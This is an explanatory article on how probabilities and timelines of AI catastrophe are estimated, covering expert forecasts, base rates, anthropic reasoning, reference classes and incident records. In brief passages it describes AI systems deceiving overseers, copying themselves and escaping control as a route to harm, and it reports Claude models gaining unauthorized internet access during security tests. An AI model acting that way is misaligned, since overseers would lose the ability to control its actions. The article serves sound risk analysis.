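# Estimating the Probability and Timing of AI Catastrophe: What Evidence Can Support

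## What an estimate of AI catastrophe says

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning an event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money lost. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's probability that AI will cause one is informally called p(doom). Estimates come from historical records, tests of AI systems, models, surveys and forecasting contests. They range from a fraction of one percent this century to more than ten percent within a decade.

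The higher figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. The lower figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among its superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments, and 3% among its AI specialists.

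Comparing two such figures requires knowing the outcome, date and conditions that go with each. Here, the differences in outcome and date make the conflict sharper. The XPT counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly wider than the death of all humans, and 2100 is much later than 2036. Anyone who gives more than 10% to the narrower outcome by the earlier date must give at least as much to the wider outcome by the later one. The two forecasts therefore disagree by a factor of at least 26, though part of the gap may reflect the four years of AI progress between them.

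Most of the other statements that month leave out too much for even this comparison. Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, but gave no probability, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also gave no probability, but he expects a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die, if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his statement alongside a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", an outcome that is not defined. The same article attributes a 10% to 20% estimate for extinction to the AI pioneer Geoffrey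 Hinton and mentions no date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, likened Hubinger's figure to a 10% median from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. As Nolan describes it, though, that median had no ten-year deadline and concerned humanity losing control of advanced AI.

The September statements are evidence of what the speakers believe. Because the people who replied to Coxon chose to do so, their replies cannot show what the typical researcher thinks. Critics suspected the companies of promoting their products before a stock offering. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reports Coxon's answer that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, as well as a Pentagon official's dismissal of the warning as a "doom loop". Some critics, including Gold (2026) in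 *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, object to putting numbers on the risk at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom) and that the scenarios it covers vary from speaker to speaker.

### Outcomes and routes

Four thresholds recur in the literature, and between them the death toll varies by a factor of more than a hundred million.

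- **Fewer than 5,000 people alive.** This is the XPT's definition of extinction.
- **More than 10% of humanity dead within five years.** The XPT called this a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people but took decades to do it.
- **More than a million deaths or $100 billion lost.** Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this line when they asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over repeated anonymous rounds. They also counted intangible harm on a civilizational scale, such as the collapse of democracy.
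- **At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.** The Forecasting Research Institute put this question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting survey that it repeats in waves.

The two lower thresholds use the word "or", so a software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of harm may not be equivalent, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. So two specialists who both answer 15% may have quite different events in mind.

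Changing the threshold alone can greatly change an estimate. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

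An outcome cannot be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it. Any AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, yet *Probability of AI caused disaster* found thinly traded prediction markets pricing the former at 56% and the latter at 55%.

An existential catastrophe is harder to place on this scale, because it need not begin with mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides its probability into two branches. If C is a specified catastrophe and E an existential outcome, then

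P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

If C has a probability of 10% and one in five such catastrophes ends in an existential outcome, the first branch has a probability of 2%. The second branch covers cases such as a gradual loss of human agency through institutions, without any single disaster. A count of deaths would miss these cases.

Writers usually distinguish three routes to harm. Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. An accident is an unintended failure, such as an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop an AI system that pursues its own aims, deceives its overseers or copies itself. The routes overlap, and a single disaster can fall under several of the 24 headings that Saeri and colleagues used, so adding up their 24 probabilities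 would count some events more than once.

### Conditions

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Many published figures are conditional, and people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat them. The specialists in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organizations add no new safeguards. Only five stayed above 10% when the specialists assumed that organizations would adopt pragmatic safeguards.

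Hubinger's post stated no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards" when summarizing it, which would make it a different and weaker claim. The headline also changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, describe this tendency of policymakers and the media to treat one end of a range as the prediction.

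To turn conditional probabilities into an overall one, a forecaster weights each by the probability of its condition. The median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who accepted these figures and thought rapid progress 25% likely would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Someone who accepted the same figures but thought rapid progress 75% likely would arrive at 8%.

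Rowe and Beard also point out that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. An alarming estimate may lead people to take precautions that make the event less likely. Rowe and Beard read most estimates as assuming that people will keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they do now.

### Belief, frequency and scoring

Probability has two common meanings. Frequentists define it as how often an event happens in a long record. Rowe and Beard's example is an extinction-level asteroid impact, which has about one chance in ten million per year. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. Bayesians define probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. AI has never caused an extinction, so a p(doom) can only be a degree of belief, though frequencies of other events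 may inform it. Saeri and colleagues likewise caution that their own figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Degrees of belief can still be tested if there are enough of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

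Suppose Anna and Ben forecast five events, and one of them happens. Anna gives 20% to each, so her Brier score is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16. Ben gives 70% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others, so his score is (0.09 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.026. Lower scores are better. Anna is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but Ben scores better because, unlike her, he could tell which event was coming.

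Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Rowe and Beard quote Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world cannot undergo experimental verification, "or at least, not more than once". Anyone alive to score the forecasts will find that extinction has not happened and that the lowest forecast did best. That result would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of extinction over ten years were 10%, humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so survival is only about 1.1 times as probable if the risk is near zero as if it is 10%. Forecasts about the lower thresholds can be scored, and LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion will have an answer by the end of 2050.

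### The hazard rate

Forecasts with different deadlines need a common unit. The usual one is the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h per year, the chance of getting through t years without the event is exp(−ht), and the cumulative probability is

P = 1 − exp(−ht).

If the yearly rate h is constant, a cumulative probability P over t years implies h = −ln(1 − P) / t. A forecast of 10% by 2100, made in 2026, covers 74 years and gives h = 0.105 / 74, or about 0.14% a year. A forecast of 10% in ten years gives 0.105 / 10, or about 1.05% a year. If that second rate stayed constant until 2100, the cumulative probability would be 1 − exp(−0.0105 × 74), about 54%. Two forecasts of 10% over different periods can therefore imply yearly risks that differ more than sevenfold.

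*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts the XPT forecasts to annual risks with the year-by-year version of this formula, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) for n years, which gives nearly the same results when the risk is small. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005% a year. In annual terms, the gap between the superforecasters and Hubinger grows from a factor of 26 to roughly 200.

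That comparison depends on a constant rate, which there are good reasons to doubt. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. Most of his 10% must therefore fall late in the decade. After that, the rate could rise further as more powerful systems spread, or fall as safeguards improve. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

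For a given risk in the first decade, uncertainty about the rate lowers the long-run probability of catastrophe. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that AI is harmless and that it carries a 20% risk per decade. Her probability of catastrophe is 10% for the first decade. By 2100 it is about 40%, compared with 54% if the risk were a constant 10% per decade, because each decade without catastrophe makes her more confident that AI is harmless.

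The LEAP medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity do not fit a constant rate either. The table gives the cumulative forecasts and the yearly rates they imply for each period, counting from mid-2026 to the end of each forecast year.

| | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress: cumulative probability | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow AI progress: yearly rate in the period | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
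| Rapid AI progress: cumulative probability | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid AI progress: yearly rate in the period | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Under rapid progress, the implied rate halves after 2050. Under slow progress, it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back. These rates come from medians of separate answers, so they are only a rough guide and may not describe any one forecaster's view.

### Timing and probability together

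The chance of catastrophe by a given date depends on when AI acquires dangerous capabilities and how large the risk is once it has them. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no risk before those capabilities arrive and a constant 2% a year afterwards. If they arrive in five years, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 5), or 9.5%. If they arrive in fifteen years, it is zero. Over 74 years, the chances are 75% and 69%. The ten-year delay removes all of the risk for the decade but only slightly reduces the risk for the century, so a ten-year forecast is largely a forecast about the speed of AI progress.

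The danger may also be concentrated in a single transition, such as the first time a company builds a system able to escape human control. The probability of catastrophe by a given date is then the probability that the transition has happened by that date, multiplied by the probability that it goes wrong. One person may be certain that the transition will come within ten years and think it 10% likely to end in catastrophe, while another thinks it only 20% likely to come in that time but 50% likely to end in catastrophe. Both put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10%. For 2100, the first person's estimate is still 10%, while the second's could be as high as 50%. Evidence that doubled the second person's probability of an early transition would raise their ten-year estimate to 20%, but would give the first person, who is already certain of the timing, no reason to change theirs.

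## Historical base rates for events that have never happened

Forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for the specifics of the case. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so the observed base rate is zero, but a few decades without one do not show that it is impossible. There are several ways to estimate a probability above zero from such a record, and the result depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster counts.

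### The rule of succession

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It treats history as a series of trials, or occasions on which the event could have happened. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

For a given p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p gives

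∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 trials without the event is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of n trials without the event, gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that the event doesn't occur in the next trial given that it didn't occur in the first n. The chance that the next trial produces the event is therefore **1/(n + 2)**. The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

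AI became a research field at a Dartmouth workshop in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there have been 70 trials without an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for a catastrophe in the next year and 74/145, or about 51%, for at least one in the 74 years to 2100.

The 51% can't be taken at face value. The rule gives the same 51% to human extinction caused solely by an American AI and to human extinction caused solely by a Chinese one, since neither has happened. At most one of these can ever happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, as they do here. The error comes from the rule's starting assumption that an event has a probability of 1/2 when there are no trials on record. That assumption would have put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the field's first year at 50%.

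The estimate also depends on how trials are counted, though the starting date matters far more than the calendar unit. Counting months instead of years gives 840 past trials and 888 future ones, and the probability by 2100 is still 51%. Starting the count at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 leaves only four past years without a catastrophe and raises the probability to 94%. Starting it with the first *Homo sapiens*, some 200,000 years ago, lowers the probability to 0.04%.

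A forecaster can also count equal units of AI research effort as trials, instead of years. If the total effort ever spent doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as many trials as the whole past, and the rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in that period. Counting calendar years gives 6.6%.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, corrected the starting assumption and applied the rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. A prior is a probability assigned before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson's priors were "semi-informative" because they took account of when AI research began, how fast its inputs grow and how often comparable research succeeds, but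 ignored how capable AI systems had become.

The forecaster chooses f, the probability of success on the first trial. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n),

and the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again.

Davidson's central value of f, the first-trial probability, was 1/300 for a calendar year. He chose it by looking at how often research fields reach ambitious goals, how often technologies transform society and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period. Setting f to 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. The estimate depends mostly on the choice of f, because those 64 years lower the yearly chance only from 1/300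 to 1/364.

Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort and in computing power. Both had been growing quickly, so each coming year contained more trials, which raised the probability. Weighing the versions together, he estimated the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). These estimates are now out of date, and by design they exclude all evidence of what AI systems can do, including everything since 2021.

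They also concern the arrival of AGI, which need not be a catastrophe. Someone who accepted the 20% and gave AGI a 10% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%.

### What human survival rules out

A long enough record without an event puts an upper bound on its rate, whatever prior the forecaster starts from. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this idea to bound the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, surviving that long would be about a million times less probable than at a rate near zero, so they treat higher rates as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be ten times less probable, and they conclude with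 modest confidence that the true rate is lower than that. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Other records are consistent with the upper bound. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

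The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious ceiling.

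By the same method, survival so far is only weak evidence about the risk from AI. Under the tenfold standard that produced the 1 in 87,000 figure, the 70 years since 1956 rule out only extinction rates above about 3% a year. Hubinger's forecast, at a little over 1% a year, is well below that limit. Even the 3% limit is too strict, because it counts years like those of the 1960s, when no program could have killed everyone. If the danger began with ChatGPT, four years of survival rule out only rates above 44% a year.

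The upper limit on natural risk is still useful for comparison. The lowest of the forecasts for AI, the XPT superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 20,000 a year, is more than four times the probable limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for all natural causes combined.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can find the extinction of their own species in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters therefore make the risk look too low. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave no one to observe them.

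Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given stretch of the past and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Of all possible histories, 50% have no eruption, 5% have an eruption with survivors, and 45% have an eruption that kills everyone. Among the histories that contain people today, only 5 in 55, or 9%, include an eruption. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

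Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had raised the same worry about disasters that could destroy the Earth. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, however often such disasters destroy planets.

Thomas (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

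In the volcano example, suppose a person is unsure whether the chance of an eruption was 50% or 5%, but knows that humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving one.

1. Humanity survives with probability 55% if the chance of an eruption was 50%, and 95.5% if it was 5%. Survival therefore favors the lower figure by a factor of 1.74.
2. Given survival, the chance of finding no eruption in the past is 90.9% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. A quiet record favors the lower figure by a further factor of 1.09.
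3. Together the factors come to 1.9. This is exactly 95% divided by 50%, the ratio for someone who watched from a safe distance and saw no eruption.

Thomas compares people on Earth with an observer on Mars, who should reach the same conclusion even though the observer's existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. The calculation by Ćirković and colleagues fixes the chance of an eruption at 50%, so it leaves out the first step.

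Some disagreement remains over how observers should reason about being one among many. In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the title of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden described a case with two inhabited planets where the cancellation seemed incomplete. The probability of a high-risk hypothesis was 38.5% under one principle for such reasoning and 35.7% under a rival principle. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed the difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers will ever exist, and Finnveden found this persuasive. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) could make the original argument work only by assuming a very large number of inhabited planets and a very particular choice of which observers to count.

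Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested their ceiling against the problem. They modeled how long early humans took to become able to study their own past. When they assumed this depended on a single chance step, even an extremely improbable one, the ceiling rose by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that produced scientists would have done so quickly, and their scientists would find a history shorter than the 200,000 years we find. The ceiling fails only if science was almost certain to take around 200,000 years to appear. They consider that implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread elsewhere.

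This dispute matters little for AI. The anthropic shadow could only weaken the evidence from survival, and 70 years of survival is already weak evidence. The shadow also would not prevent us from observing a smaller disaster, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it.

### Borrowed records

Because AI's record is so short, forecasters look to the longer records of things that resemble it. Freitas-Groff compiled the main comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. For each, he calculated a chance of human extinction during the first fifty years of superhuman AGI by taking weighted averages of several estimates. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which he calculated from odds, gives very small estimates much more influence.

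| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Earlier technologies that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Species that met a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 0 to 67% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% | near 0 to 58.5% |

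The last row is the least relevant to extinction. It counts events such as car recalls and drug withdrawals, which show how often products fail but not whether a failure could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff also extrapolates from incidents involving existing AI systems, but calls the fit poor.

**Past technologies.** No invention has caused human extinction, so this class has the same problem as AI's own record. Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing one. A list of seven threatening inventions yields 6.3%, and a list of 81 yields 0.6%, the two ends of his range. The estimate again depends on what counts as one trial. Nuclear weapons could be one entry, or the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the ballistic missile could be three.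 He acknowledges that the results also depend heavily on the prior. Without a prior, the record rules out much less. He calculates that even if the extinction rate were 5.5% per invention with the longer list, or 49% with the shorter one, there would still be a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions.

**Historical causes of mass death.** In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found 17 events in recorded history that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven came after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Above the 1% threshold, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. He therefore estimates the chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2%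 a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

That 5% comes from a curve, and counting events directly gives a lower figure. Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists only two events that killed more than 10% of humanity: the Plague of Justinian, which killed 15% between 541 and 549, and the Black Death, which killed 27% between 1346 and 1353. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half the rate from the curve. On these dates and death tolls, the Black Death would also meet the XPT's threshold of 10% within five years, although Astral Codex Ten considered it too slow.

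The curve also can't be extended to extinction. For a disaster that kills 100% of the population, it gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, nearly three times the rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat as almost impossible. The largest disasters must be rarer than the curve implies, perhaps because epidemics and famines ease as populations thin out.

The rate may also have changed. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, but only one of each in the second half. He suspects that many older disasters are missing because records are poor. His draft also raises the question of whether to measure the rate per year or per doubling of world output. Output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries, so a rate per doubling would predict far more disasters per decade now than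 a rate per year.

Steinhardt argues for including AI because it shares traits with the causes of past disasters. Epidemics spread through organisms that copy themselves and adapt, and wars involve coordinated groups seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers can train them to coordinate. No technology had caused a disaster on his list by itself, so he considers novelty alone a poor reason for alarm. In the draft, he expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years. That estimate was his own judgment, and he left its justification to a later post.

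**Displacement by a stronger species or society.** About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them. This is the source of the highest figures in Freitas-Groff's compilation, and it matches a common argument that people may one day depend on AI as gorillas now depend on people. But humans are only one intelligent species. If the comparison covers all eight species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no extinctions, the average falls from 50% to about 6%. Across some 450 species of primate, it falls to 0.1%. The 50% figure suits a forecaster who thinks AI will be to humans what humans were to mammoths, but one who thinks only that AI will be cleverer than humans has reason to use the lower figures.

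The pattern of large-mammal extinctions gives some guidance on the risk from AI. Steinhardt's draft records that 67% of the larger mammal species disappeared in Australia and its neighboring islands, but only 5% in southern Africa and Arabia, where animals had evolved alongside humans. People have had no such chance to adapt to AI. However, they are designing it, an advantage the extinct mammals lacked, and they live almost everywhere. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) stresses that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across that range of environments to cause extinction.

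Contact between human societies is a closer comparison in some ways, since both sides could plan. In Mexico, the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20 killed about 6 million people, and another epidemic in 1545–48 killed about 9 million. Steinhardt notes that disease caused most of the deaths in the European colonization of the Americas. AI does not carry germs, which weakens the analogy. Freitas-Groff replies that disease, predation and over-harvesting are all ways a newcomer expands without regard for its neighbors, and that AI could do this by other means.

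This reference class also provides little evidence about timing. The megafauna died out over about 36,000 years. To get a fifty-year figure, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would act at a biological pace, in which case the expected losses round to zero. The other half goes to the possibility that computing speed would compress the whole process into fifty years.

The weaker party may also lose control without dying out. To estimate this outcome, Freitas-Groff uses figures such as the half of the world's land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and corporations hold. He estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures are mostly shares of resources, and treating them as probabilities of a permanent loss of control would need a further argument, because a government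 can hold a fifth of a country's wealth and still answer to its voters.

### Whether poor comparisons can still bound an estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who oppose numerical estimates of extinction risk more generally, argue that no past event is similar enough to supply a base rate. A related objection is that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, that their spread suggests a reasonable range, and that they show which analogy a forecaster must accept to reach a given number.

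His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is too wide to settle much. Their averages run from 0.03% to 4%, and most of that gap comes from the choice of mean. The geometric mean suits several rough measurements of the same quantity. Here the uncertainty is about which reference class applies, so the arithmetic mean is better. It weights each class's estimate by the chance that the class is the right one, just as a forecaster weights conditional probabilities by the chance of each condition.

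On that basis, even poor reference classes constrain a forecast. Someone who gives the species comparison a 10% chance of being right, and accepts its 6.7% average, cannot consistently put the probability of extinction in the first fifty years below 0.67%, even if the other comparisons imply no risk. To put it above 10%, a forecaster who otherwise trusts the record of asteroids and biological weapons would need to give at least a 20% chance to the harshest version of the species comparison, in which AI does to humans what humans did to megafauna.

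Both limits depend on the weights, which the historical record does not supply. They are also less reliable than the upper limit on natural extinction risk, where the likely direction of error is known because modern humans are probably no more exposed to asteroids than their ancestors were. Freitas-Groff thinks the figures for asteroids and similar threats are probably too low for AI, because an AI could pursue people deliberately. He has no strong view on whether the species comparison gives figures that are too high or too low. All of these limits apply only after superhuman AGI exists. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that it never arrives would have to halve them, to 0.34% and 5%.

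## Recorded harms, near misses and safety tests

Besides analogies such as asteroids, epidemics and the extinction of mammoths, forecasters can use AI's own record. It consists of thousands of small harms, a few dozen known episodes in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, and the results of safety tests. Nothing in this record comes close to the death of a tenth of humanity, so using it to forecast a catastrophe requires extrapolating from smaller events.

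### What the incident collections count

The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects "harms or near harms" from AI, mostly through press reports. Its editors number each incident, and the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups news articles into events, and language models then sort the events. An incident is an event in which AI led to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The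 monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 by early October, an increase of roughly 24 entries a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July, fewer than two a day.

Much of the gap comes from what each collection includes. The OECD's hazards include a speech by SoftBank's chief executive about the dangers of superintelligence, an appeal for regulation by the United Nations human rights commissioner, and Jacob Coxon's warning after he left Anthropic. A forecaster who cited a rising number of hazards to support Coxon's warning would be counting the warning as evidence for itself. The monitor also splits some events into several entries. One wave of attacks on South Korean banks and lenders accounts for at least three entries with the same date.

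Neither total is weighted by severity. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to a system that misread graduates' names at an Arizona college, and one to a targeting system, reportedly using AI, that press reports linked to a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school.

The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the website Globaia. The news site TechRound gives 346 for the same year and database. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so a total depends on when someone looks it up. It also depends on where the editors look. Atherton reported 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, compared with the 148 for the three months to July. But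 at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because he came across election deepfakes there and worked backward through the local press. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, a forecaster must divide it by exposure, the number of occasions on which AI could have done harm. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, the rate per use falls by a quarter. No public source records how much people use AI across all products. As a substitute, the OECD reports incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and this share has fallen. But more AI news about stock offerings would also lower the share, even if no system became safer. Coverage also changes with media fashion. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how attention moves between themes such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media.

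The rate of incidents per use indicates whether AI systems are becoming safer, but the yearly chance of catastrophe also depends on how much people use them. If use grows tenfold and the rate per use halves, there will be five times as many incidents.

Companies can measure exposure better from their own logs, though they still have to choose what to divide by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it scanned some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others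 as severe. Dividing the four incidents by that total gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, partly because few of the transcripts gave a model any opportunity for such an incident. A first pass flagged only 2% of them for signs of internet access.

### Extending small losses to large ones

Insurers price storms larger than any in their files, and engineers design dams for floods that nobody has seen. Both start from events common enough to count and fit a curve that relates size to frequency. For many kinds of loss, the upper end of the curve is close to a power law,

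N(x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α).

Here N(x) is the number of events per year larger than x, N₀ is the number larger than a threshold x₀, and α is the tail exponent. When α is lower, N(x) falls more slowly as x increases.

Suppose AI causes ten losses a year above $10 million. A loss of $100 billion is 10,000 times as large, or four tenfold steps up. If α is 1, each step makes events ten times rarer, so losses above $100 billion occur at a rate of 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. If α is 0.7, each step makes them only about five times rarer, so the rate is 10 × 10^(−2.8), or about 0.016 a year, which is once in about 63 years. The chance of at least one such loss within a decade is 1% if α is 1 and 15% if α is 0.7.

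Both exponents are realistic. Steinhardt's curve for historical disasters has an exponent of about 1. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach.

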